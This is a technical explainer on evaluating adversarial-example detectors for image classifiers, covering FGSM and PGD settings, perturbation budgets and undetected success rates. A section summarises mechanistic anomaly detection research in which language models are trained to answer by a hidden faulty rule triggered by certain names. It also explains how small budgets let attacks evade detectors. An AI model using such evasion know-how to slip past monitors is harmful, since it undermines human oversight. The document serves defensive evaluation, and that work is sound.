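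The AUROC of 0.13 probably has a cause similar to that of feature squeezing's failure. Bhusal and colleagues found that, on colour images, noise changes the logits of clean images more than those of attacked ones, so PASA treats a small change as suspicious. PGD can drive the wrong class's logit very high with a finely tuned pattern. Strong noise would disrupt that pattern and change the logits a lot, so PASA would treat the image as clean. Bhusal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

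PASA's thresholds come from clean images, but Bhusal and colleagues used attacked images to choose its noise level, picking the one that detected attacks best.

### Detectors built for out-of-distribution inputs

Many detectors fitted to normal data are designed to identify out-of-distribution inputs, such as a photograph of a kind of object absent from the classifier's training data. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 of them on attacked images. Each uses the features, logits or probabilities of a trained classifier. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

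Several of these detectors treat strong evidence for any class as a sign of a normal input. One of them, the energy detector, computes the score log Σ exp(*z<sub>c</sub>*) over the logits *z<sub>c</sub>* and flags low values. Suppose a clean image has logits of 5, 1 and 0, for a score of 5.0. FGSM might change them to 2.5, 3 and 0, which lowers the score to 3.5, so the detector flags the image. PGD might change them to −2, 15 and 0, which raises the score to 15, so the image looks more normal than the clean one. The AUROCs in the table show the same reversal.

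| Detector | What it measures | CIFAR-10: FGSM | PGD | ImageNet: FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | confidence in the top class | 0.811 | 0.436 | 0.705 | 0.041 |
| Energy | combined size of the logits | 0.810 | 0.396 | 0.744 | 0.001 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to similar clean activations | 0.821 | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.557 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | distance to a class centre, less distance to the overall centre | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.733 | 0.952 |
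| Mahalanobis | distance to a class centre | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.529 | 0.9995 |

Of the 16 detectors, 11 scored below chance on PGD for CIFAR-10 and 13 did for ImageNet, but none scored below chance on FGSM. Reversing the energy score would raise its ImageNet AUROC on PGD to 0.999 but lower it on FGSM to 0.256. A rule that flags both unusually high and unusually low energy scores would probably catch many images from both attacks, at least when the attacker ignores the detector.

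The plain Mahalanobis detector was the best of the 16 on PGD images from ImageNet and the worst on FGSM images. The distance argument explains this result if PGD drives the activations far beyond the normal range and FGSM leaves them near it. Lorenz and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM because it is a weaker attack than PGD. That advice is sound for measuring a classifier's robustness, but testing this detector only with PGD would hide its main weakness and make it look nearly perfect.

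### Students that imitate the classifier

Student–teacher detectors come from factory inspection, where companies have many pictures of good parts and few of defective ones. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts the method to attacked images. The teacher *T* is a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the classifier under attack. Ten small student networks *S<sub>n</sub>* learn from clean images only to reproduce the teacher's features, each processing one small patch at a time.

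For each position in the image, the detector computes the students' average error *e* and their disagreement with one another *v*, where *S̄* is the average of the students' outputs and *M* is the number of students:

$$e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_n \|S_n - T\|^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_n \|S_n - \bar S\|^2 .$$

It then standardizes each quantity using its mean and standard deviation on clean data, adds the two results and averages over the image. Expanding the squares gives *e* = ‖*S̄* − *T*‖² + *v*, so the error *e* already includes the disagreement *v*, and the score counts disagreement twice.

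A small change δ to the image moves the teacher's features by *J<sub>T</sub>*δ and a student's by *J<sub>S</sub>*δ, where the matrices *J* hold the networks' derivatives, so the gap between them changes by (*J<sub>T</sub>* − *J<sub>S</sub>*)δ. PGD chooses a change that affects the teacher strongly, which should widen the gap for each unit of pixel change. FGSM usually makes a larger change, and its noise is unlike anything the students saw in training. The method therefore combines the two ideal detectors from the earlier thought experiment, and which attack scores higher depends on which effect is stronger.

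Rojas reports the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. The table shows this area divided by 0.2, which is the average detection rate over that range. Random guessing would give 10%. The results are for a budget of 8/255, with PGD taking 20 steps. LID is the local intrinsic dimensionality detector that Harder and colleagues also tested.

| Dataset | Attack | Student–teacher | Mahalanobis | LID |
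|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | FGSM | 97% | 61% | 35% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | PGD | 92% | 78% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 58% | 99% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44% | 84% | 35% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 20% | 55% | 41% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 12% | 77% | 27% |

The student–teacher detector did better on FGSM than on PGD on all three datasets, except at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, 4/255, where its detection rate was 17% on FGSM and 23% on PGD. At 32/255 on ImageNet, its average detection rate was 98% on FGSM and 34% on PGD. Its score therefore seems to depend more on pixel noise than on the shift in the teacher's features.

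Rojas describes PGD as the more effective attack and the harder one to detect, and bases most of the analysis on it. But in the thesis's Mahalanobis results, PGD was easier to detect than FGSM on house numbers and on ImageNet. The test sets include attacked images that failed to fool the classifier. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the classifier got 46.5% of FGSM images right, compared with 0.35% of PGD images.

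The versions of the Mahalanobis and LID detectors in this table combine several layers using weights learned from attacked images, which were FGSM images for the Mahalanobis detector. The students in the third detector learned only from clean images, but Rojas used FGSM images to choose which version of the trained students to keep. He argues that this choice should matter less than it would for a supervised detector.

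Differences in how the defender combines the layers may explain why detectors with the same name give different results. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector that Harder and colleagues tested did better on FGSM than on PGD, while the plain one among the 16 had an AUROC of 51.3% on FGSM and 84.2% on PGD. Weights learned from FGSM images could favour early layers, where FGSM's noise is strongest. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different networks.

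### Mechanistic anomaly detection

AI safety research uses anomaly detectors of this kind more broadly, to look for signs that a model is producing its output for "unusual reasons", as *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* puts it. This search is called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that predicts what a vault's security cameras will show. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays in place, but also if a thief tampers with them. The model's prediction is the same in both cases, so the aim is to distinguish them by how the model reaches it. An adversarial example is a simpler case, where the classifier answers "truck" because of a pattern that someone added.

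EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, first tried the idea on language models. It trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when the prompt contained another. It then fitted detectors to activations from correct answers to easy questions and tested whether they flagged the faulty rule on hard ones. Among the detectors that judged each input as it arrived, Mahalanobis distance on activations did best, with an average AUROC of 0.87.

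The group then applied the same detector to image classifiers. On a standard classifier, it detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist attacks, it did no better than chance. The post does not give the attack or ε. These details matter because, in the results above, the choice between FGSM and PGD alone changed a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.53 to nearly 1. EleutherAI also did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors.

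A second detector used attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if the researchers altered part of the activations. Its results on the standard classifier varied a lot from layer to layer. On the robust classifier, it was slightly better than chance at most layers. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* says in its summary that adversarial examples in image classifiers are relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques, but its results support this only for the standard classifier.

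Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that no detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROCs on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8. On images, the detector that Keenan and colleagues published in 2026 scored above 0.8 on both FGSM and PGD.

### Why a robust classifier could hide an attack

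The most likely explanation for the chance-level result is that robust training keeps the activations from moving much. This is an inference, because EleutherAI did not report how far the activations moved in either classifier. Rojas similarly speculates that a more robust classifier might weaken Mahalanobis and LID detectors.

Because the score is a squared distance, a smaller shift in the activations makes detection much weaker. In the layer with 512 activations, the attack must move them by about 6.3 standard deviations of normal variation for the detector to reach an AUROC of 0.8. If robust training cuts the shift to a third of that, the score rises by only a ninth as much, and the AUROC falls to 0.54. The shift is measured relative to the spread of clean activations, so this argument fails if robust training shrinks that spread just as much.

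The direction of the shift could matter too. A robust classifier ignores many faint patterns, so an attack may have to alter features that also vary a lot between ordinary pictures. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to changes in those features. In the example with two correlated activations, a shift along their shared direction scored 1.05 and an equally long shift against it scored 20. The detector might then score an attacked cat like an ordinary cat that is hard to classify.

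A robust classifier still classifies many attacked images correctly. If EleutherAI's test set included those images, some of the attacks the detector missed had not caused a misclassification.

Two other findings support this. The trace of iterative attacks that Zhou and Patel found also nearly vanished on a robust network. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that the distance between the average activations for normal and faulty answers explained how well the detectors worked on language models.

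Measuring the activation shift in both classifiers, relative to its variation on clean inputs, would test the main explanation directly. Researchers could also raise ε for the robust classifier until the attack succeeds as often as it does on the standard one. If the detector's AUROC then rose to about 0.8, the small shift would be the likely cause of the chance-level result. If it stayed at chance, the direction of the shift would be a better explanation.

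## Choosing the perturbation budget

Most papers take a fixed perturbation budget ε from earlier work, usually 8/255. One could instead choose ε by its effect, raising it on a robust classifier until an attack works as often as it does on an ordinary one. A larger ε raises the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but it usually also makes those inputs easier to detect. An attacker who wants to cause an error without being detected may therefore do best with a budget well below the largest one allowed.

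### Which attacked inputs count

Before comparing budgets, a tester has to decide which attacked inputs to count in the detection rate, because this choice can reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose the tester attacks the same 1,000 images with FGSM and with PGD, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly before the attacks.

| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the classifier | 400 | 980 |
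| Flagged among these | 300 | 833 |
| Attacks that fail | 600 | 20 |
| Flagged among these | 600 | 17 |
| Detection rate, all attacked images | 90% | 85% |
| Detection rate, successful attacks only | 75% | 85% |
| Successful attacks not flagged | 100 | 147 |

The detector does better on FGSM if every attacked image counts, but better on PGD if only the successful attacks count. Its 90% on FGSM comes mostly from the 600 failed attacks, all of which it flagged. PGD still causes more undetected wrong answers, 147 compared with 100 for FGSM, because it succeeds more often.

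Dividing the last row by the 1,000 attacked images gives the undetected success rate:

$$\text{undetected success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{miss rate on successful attacks}.$$

The undetected success rate, the share of attacks that fool the classifier and escape the detector, is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% for FGSM and 0.98 × 0.15 = 14.7% for PGD. Lorenz and colleagues report it because the attack success rate alone ignores the chance that a defender notices the change. *A Few Large Shifts* reports one minus this rate as the accuracy of the classifier and detector together. At a budget of 8/255, for example, an attack that only queries the classifier's output fooled it on 94.46% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding the detector, with its false positive rate set at 5%, cut the undetected success rate to 2.38%, so the detector missed about one successful attack in 40.

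Failed attacks are worth counting too, because they are still evidence that someone is tampering with the inputs, and a deployed detector has no true labels to show which attacks succeeded. Dropping the failures also gives each attack a different test set. In the example, FGSM's detection rate would come from 400 images and PGD's from 980, and the 400 are probably the easiest images to attack.

An attack that fails to change the classifier's answer does no harm by itself, and flagging the image deprives the user of a correct answer. If detecting failed attacks counts toward a detector's score, a tester can raise the score by choosing a weak attack that makes large, obvious changes.

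*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) treats failed attacks differently. Its detector uses two distance measures to compare an image's features with each class's average features, and flags the image if the measures point to different classes. An attacked image counts as a true positive if the detector flags it or the system still classifies it correctly. Recall is therefore one minus the undetected success rate, and in the example recall would be 90% for FGSM and 85.3% for PGD. This is a sensible measure of the whole system, but it is easy to mistake for a detection rate. A detector that never flagged anything would have a recall of 60% on the FGSM images.

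Like the detection rate, the undetected success rate is hard to interpret unless the false positive rate is fixed. It also depends on the starting images. If the classifier already misclassifies 100 of 1,000 clean images and the tester counts them as successes, the attack success rate is 10% before the attacker changes any image.

### How the results change with ε

In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, Long, Lin and Yang (2024) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 at seven budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Their own detector repeatedly erases part of an image, fills the gap with an inpainting network, and measures how much the image and the classifier's logits change. At 1/255, feature squeezing did slightly better than their detector, which beat all the others. From 2/255 to 6/255, their detector did best. From 8/255 upwards, their detector, feature squeezing, Mahalanobis distance, LID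 and a detector based on the density of normal activations all did very well, so a test at 8/255 alone would hardly have distinguished these five.

Long and colleagues kept only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, so the sweep probably used a different test set at each budget. At 1/255, the set would contain only images that a tiny change can make the classifier get wrong. Long and colleagues also trained a second, small classifier on each detector's readings, using attacked images. The second classifier can learn to treat unusually low readings as suspicious, which may be why feature squeezing did well on PGD here but scored below chance in the PASA comparison.

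Lorenz and colleagues give exact figures for a similar sweep that used AutoAttack against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The table covers their Fourier detector, which uses logistic regression on the classifier's feature maps. The false positive rates are calculated from the F1 scores, assuming 300 clean test images as before. The last column estimates the undetected success rate at a 5% false positive rate, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

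| ε | Attack success | Successful attacks missed | Clean images flagged (derived) | Undetected success | Undetected success at 5% false positives (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 2.0% | 2% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7.3% | 11% | 7.3% | 15% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 14.0% | 20% | 13.2% | 36% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 30.3% | 31% | 17.1% | 42% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 40.7% | 43% | 9.4% | 21% |

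AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image at 8/255, but the detector caught almost all of them. At 0.5/255 the detector missed many more, but the attack seldom worked. The share of images that both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector was highest at 1/255, at 17%, although the attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time. The published figures understate the problem at small budgets, because the detector also flagged up to 43% of clean images there. With the false positive rate held at 5%, the estimated share still peaks at 1/255 but rises to 42%.

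The worst budget for the defender depends on the classifier and the detector. When the same kind of detector read only the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, undetected success peaked at 29.9%, at a budget of 2/255. Against the feature-map detector on 32 × 32 ImageNet, undetected success rose as the budget shrank, from 0% at 8/255 to 18.6% at 0.5/255, the smallest budget tested. AutoAttack still fooled that classifier on 92.8% of images at 0.5/255, so shrinking the changes made the attack only slightly less likely to fool it.

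*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that the attack success rate on medical images also barely changed with the budget. With full access to the model, attackers fooled convolutional networks 93.1% to 94.1% of the time at every budget from 2/255 to 32/255, and vision transformers at least 99.5% of the time. A detection test at 8/255 on these models therefore uses changes at least four times as large as an attacker needs.

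A larger ε does not always make an attack easier to detect. For Li and Shoukry's detector on CIFAR-10, recall against PGD fell from 0.81 at ε = 2/255 to 0.78 at ε = 4/255, and undetected success, as they define it, rose from 19% to 22%. The stronger attack may have pushed both distance measures towards the same wrong class more often, or left fewer images correctly classified.

Feature squeezing shows a larger reversal. In the PASA comparison, it scored below chance on PGD against a CIFAR-10 ResNet at 8/255 and even lower at 32/255. Li and Shoukry report that at 2/255 it caught 100% of PGD images but only 5% of FGSM images. This fits the earlier explanation that squeezing can undo a small, finely tuned change but not a large one. The classifiers differed, though, and Li and Shoukry's round percentages may come from a small sample.

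In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) swept ε from 1/255 to 8/255 with five attacks, including FGSM and PGD. Their method tests 50 images at a time, comparing the spread of the batch's activations and their response to random noise with the same measurements on known clean images. At a 5% false positive rate, it flagged essentially every attacked batch at 4/255 and above. For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it flagged 29.8% of batches at 1/255 and all of them at 2/255.

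These results don't carry over to single images. Averaging 50 independent scores cuts random variation about sevenfold. An attack that raises each score by only 0.3 standard deviations would therefore give a detection rate of about 9% on single images and 68% on batches of 50. The batches in the sweep also contained only attacked images. When four in five images were clean, the detection rate for PGD at 4/255 fell from 100% to 35%.

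### The dispute over 8/255

RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attacks, uses AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues call this setting unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the attacked images. They report that DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack are just as successful and much harder to detect. They conclude that a defence developed against AutoAttack at 8/255 may protect against an attack that would rarely work in practice.

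The main argument for keeping 8/255 is comparability. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes it as common in benchmarks of natural images such as CIFAR-10, and Teymourian and colleagues use it for most of their datasets because earlier work did. A detector tested only at 2/255 would have few published scores for comparison. A fixed budget also prevents designers from picking the one that makes their detector look best. The leading robust classifiers in the ranking still had around 60% of the baseline accuracy at 8/255 when Lorenz and colleagues wrote, so at 1/255 a tester might get too few successful attacks to evaluate a detector.

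These arguments are stronger for classifiers than for detectors. A classifier's worst-case accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255, because every change that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. But a detector that catches changes of 8/255 may miss changes of 2/255, which are often harder to detect, and an attacker with a limit of 8/255 is free to use them. A detector's score at 8/255 is therefore useful for comparison with other papers, but it doesn't measure protection against all attacks up to 8/255.

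The largest sensible budget also depends on the images. Teymourian and colleagues lowered ε to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, to avoid distorting them enough to change their true labels. The biomedical study used 4/255, followed by a test of whether 8/255 would change its conclusions. Models trained to resist the larger perturbations were consistently slightly less accurate on test images.

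The budget also has a mathematical limit. No value on the 0 to 1 scale is more than 0.5 from the middle, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. More generally, an attacker can make two pictures identical if none of their corresponding values differ by more than 2ε. If the pictures belong to different classes, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Budgets near this limit are a poor test of a detector, since a plain grey picture is easy to flag.

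### Comparing FGSM with PGD

The simplest way to compare the two attacks is to give them the same ε. Long and colleagues did this at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With a VGG19 classifier, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.946 on FGSM and 0.995 on PGD, while LID had 0.961 and 0.948. Equal budgets suit a defender who wants to know which attack is the bigger threat under a fixed limit. Even at the same ε, however, PGD fools the classifier more often, and FGSM usually changes the input more.

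A tester who wants the attacks to do equal damage can adjust each attack's ε until the success rates match. Metzen and colleagues' rule that accuracy must fall below 30% is only a rough version of this, since an attack that leaves accuracy at 28% and one that leaves it at 5% would both pass. FGSM may never match the other attacks at a reasonable ε, because raising ε increased its success rate only slightly on Inception v3.

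Matching the success rates can also widen the gap in detection. The ideal pixel-noise detector described earlier had an AUROC of 0.98 on FGSM and 0.76 on PGD when both used the same ε. If PGD needs only half of FGSM's ε to fool the classifier equally often, its noise has a quarter of the squared size, and the AUROC on PGD falls to 0.57. The gap between the attacks then grows from 0.22 to 0.41 with the same detector.

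Another design finds the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, did this with FGSM on handwritten digits, using 1,000 attacked images for each trained model. His models have an eleventh answer, "null", for anything that is not a digit, so a null answer flags the input. He trained the null class on random noise, averages of two digits and digits with shuffled pieces, but not on attacked images.

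In the per-image design, each image gets about the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, so every attack in the test succeeds. The resulting images are hard to catch with a detector that measures pixel noise. They may be easy to catch with one that measures confidence, because a classifier is often unsure when a perturbation is barely large enough to change its answer. The search should start at the smallest budget and work upwards, because FGSM can succeed at a small budget and fail at a larger one, and a search that tests large budgets first could miss the small one. The search also needs a maximum budget, or the test will include images for which the attack changes the classifier's answer only by making the image unrecognizable.

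Some comparisons of FGSM and PGD give the two attacks different values of ε without matching their success rates. *A Few Large Shifts* uses an ε of 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD in its main tests, to match earlier papers. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these are 12.75 and 5.1 brightness levels. If both attacks change every pixel value by the full ε, the squared size of FGSM's perturbation is 6.25 times that of PGD's. If FGSM does so but PGD's changes are spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, the ratio is nearly 19. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors in the tests that exclude any attack used in training.

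| Detector | CIFAR-10: FGSM at 0.05 | CIFAR-10: PGD at 0.02 | ImageNet: FGSM at 0.05 | ImageNet: PGD at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in deep layers | 61.6% | 51.2% | 89.2% | 78.0% |
| LID | 71.1% | 61.3% | 90.3% | 52.6% |
| Graph of neighbouring examples | 98.5% | 63.1% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Reconstruction of earlier layers | 99.9% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 99.99% |

The first three detectors score higher on FGSM in both datasets. This could be because FGSM is easier for them to detect or because its budget was two and a half times larger, and the table doesn't show which. The detectors can still be ranked fairly on each attack, since they all faced the same ε. The results also support one comparison between the attacks. On ImageNet, the reconstruction detector did better on PGD despite PGD's smaller budget, and equal budgets would widen that gap if a larger ε makes attacks easier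 for this detector to catch. Running PGD at 0.05 or FGSM at 0.02 would take little compute and allow comparisons at equal budgets in the other cases.

### Converting ε between scales

Many classifiers normalise an image before processing it. For each colour channel, the program subtracts the average value *m* and divides by the standard deviation σ, so a pixel value *x* becomes *z* = (*x* − *m*)/σ. Subtracting the average does not affect the size of a change, but dividing by σ does:

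$$\varepsilon_z = \frac{\varepsilon_x}{\sigma}.$$

The usual standard deviations for ImageNet photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Normalization divides pixel values by these, so the same budget is a number about 4.4 times larger on the normalized scale.

| Scale of the input values | Budget equal to 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
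| 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 |
| Normalised for ImageNet | 0.137 red, 0.140 green, 0.139 blue |

A tester who applies 0.031 directly to normalised values allows a change of only about 1.8 brightness levels. The attack will probably fool the classifier less often, and the changes will be harder to detect, so the detector will look worse than it would at the stated budget. The opposite mistake, using 0.137 on the 0 to 1 scale, allows changes of 35 levels and makes almost any detector look good. The limits for black and white also need converting, and for the red channel, whose usual average is 0.485, they become −2.12 and 2.25.

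FGSM produces the same image whether the attacker works in original or normalised pixels. Normalising by a positive σ changes the size of each gradient entry but not its sign, so a step of ε/σ in each normalised channel equals a step of ε in the original pixels. The same holds for PGD if the tester also converts its step size and starting point. An L2 budget does not convert this way, because the channels have slightly different standard deviations.

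Image files store whole brightness levels, so saving a perturbed image rounds its changes. An FGSM image made at an ε of 0.02 has changes of 5.1 levels, which become changes of 5 when it is saved. At an ε of 0.5/255, rounding either removes a change or doubles it. The last row of the AutoAttack table therefore applies only to an attacker who can pass unrounded numbers to the classifier.

The simplest way to check the budget is to subtract the original image from the attacked one and find the largest absolute difference. For FGSM, nearly every value should differ by exactly ε, apart from rounding and clipping at black and white. This check would have resolved doubts about budgets such as the ε of 0.3 that Yin and colleagues list.

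### A procedure for choosing and reporting ε

The following steps apply to attacks computed against the classifier alone.

1. State ε on the 0 to 1 scale, before normalisation, and confirm it by measuring the largest change in the attacked images.
2. Choose a ceiling before looking at any detector scores. For CIFAR-10, 8/255 allows comparison with earlier work. Use a lower one if people looking at the attacked pictures start to disagree about the true label.
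3. Take images that the classifier gets right and attack the same ones with FGSM and PGD at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A run at 16/255 shows whether the detector starts to fail on large changes.
4. Set the detector's threshold on separate clean images, for example at a 5% false positive rate, and keep both the detector and the threshold fixed across the sweep. Retraining at each budget would hide the failures that detectors trained at a large ε often have on smaller changes.
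5. For each attack and budget, report the attack success rate, the detection rates on successful and on failed attacks, the undetected success rate, and the number of images behind each figure.
6. Give the highest undetected success rate at or below the ceiling as the main result, with the figure at 8/255 beside it.
7. To compare FGSM with PGD, start with the rows where ε is equal. Then repeat the comparison at budgets where the two succeed equally often, or on the images that both attacks fool.

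Small budgets need more images because few attacks succeed. With 100 successful attacks and a detection rate of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so a five-point gap between FGSM and PGD could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 successful attacks, the standard error is 1.4 points.

If an attack rarely fools the classifier at perturbation budgets below the ceiling, its undetected success rate will be low whatever the detector does. Reporting the attack success rate alongside it shows when this is the case, and the tester should then check whether the attack is too weak before crediting the detector.

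## Choosing the number of steps and other attack settings

Once ε is fixed, a tester has little else to choose for FGSM. For PGD, the tester must also choose the number of steps, step size, starting point, number of restarts, loss function and stopping rule. So two teams can both report a detector's score on "PGD at 8/255" after testing it on very different images.

### Steps and step size

PGD needs enough steps to cross the budget. A random start can put a pixel value at the bottom of its allowed range when the most damaging value is at the top, a distance of 2ε. Since *N* steps of size α move a value by at most *N*α, PGD can reach every allowed image from every starting point only if

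$$N\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon .$$

BIM starts from the clean image, so its *N* steps of size α can reach the limit ε only if *N*α ≥ ε. This is a minimum, because a value moves back whenever its gradient changes sign. Bhusal and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of ε/10, which allow a total movement of 4ε. They ran BIM for ten steps of the same size, so a value reached the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout.

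The best-known accuracy figures for different step counts come from 2017, when Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained against PGD. One classified images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and they attacked it with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01. The other classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and they attacked it with a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2. The table is based on the assumption that they kept the step size at 0.01 for the longer MNIST runs.

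| Network | Attack | Largest movement, as a share of 2ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 67% | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 167% | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 67% | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 167% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | – | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 88% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 250% | 45.8% |

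The 40-step attack on MNIST and the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10 were too short to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and longer runs reduced both networks' accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

Steps can also be too large. In the earlier example with two pixel values and the loss 2*a* + *b* − 3*ab*, PGD reached the highest loss, 4, with steps of half the budget. With steps of 2ε, it moves from the clean image to (1, 1), then alternates between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The losses at those points are −6 and 0, so the attack never raises the loss above the clean image's loss of 0, however many steps it takes.

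Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced the fixed step size with a schedule. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it continues from the best image so far. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement (momentum).

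Without momentum, Auto-PGD starts the two-value example by jumping between the same two corners. After the first halving of its step size, it alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the loss is 0. After the second halving, it takes steps of half the budget and raises the loss to 4.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD with momentum, run for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on all four networks they examined. With fixed step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps did not give better results, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong. The gain from Auto-PGD's step-size schedule was modest, though. Average accuracy across the classifiers they tested was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version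 with steps of ε/4, which did best most often among the fixed sizes.

### Random starts and restarts

Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 runs per image, described earlier, all ended at similar losses, and the loss levelled off after a few steps. But with 40 steps, using 20 restarts instead of a single start lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, twice the drop from increasing 40 steps to 100 with a single start.

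The two results are compatible because accuracy depends on whether the loss crosses a particular level. Suppose 20 runs on one image leave the correct class with probabilities between 0.48 and 0.55, and one other class has the remaining probability. The losses lie in a narrow range, from 0.60 to 0.73, but the classifier is wrong in some runs and right in others. Restarts matter most for images like this, which are common when the classifier is robust. An ordinary classifier usually gets almost every image wrong after a single run, so restarts hardly change the attack's success rate.

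If several runs succeed on an image, the tester also has to choose which result to give the detector. Keeping the result with the highest loss favours images on which the classifier is confidently wrong, unlike keeping the first success. Choosing the result with the lowest anomaly score uses the detector's output, which makes the attack detector-aware.

### The loss function

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient, with *z<sub>i</sub>* for the logit of class *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* for its probability, is

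$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class *y*, then *p<sub>y</sub>* is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term of the gradient. With logits of 500, 100 and 0, the probability of the correct class differs from 1 by about e<sup>−400</sup>, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient can then be exactly zero, in which case FGSM returns the clean image unchanged and PGD returns its random starting point. A detector's score on those images would measure only its response to clean images or random noise.

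Dividing all the logits by 100 gives 5, 1 and 0, which leaves the classifier's answer the same and restores a usable gradient. Croce and Hein tried this kind of rescaling on a published CIFAR-10 classifier, and it was enough to make PGD much more effective. They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

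where *z*<sub>π₁</sub> and *z*<sub>π₃</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. It equals −0.8 for both sets of logits above and becomes positive once the classifier is wrong.

The choice of loss had a larger effect than the step schedule. Under Auto-PGD, average accuracy fell from 54.00% with cross-entropy to 48.53% with DLR. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy but 0% under a version of DLR that targets specific wrong classes.

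The choice of loss should also affect some detectors directly. Scaling up all the logits by the same factor can raise cross-entropy but leaves DLR unchanged, so the energy detector, which large logits fool, might catch more of the images made with DLR. This prediction comes from the formulas and would need to be tested.

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a tester does not have to choose these settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using the DLR loss against each of nine target classes. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published classifiers, and the difference was more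 than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

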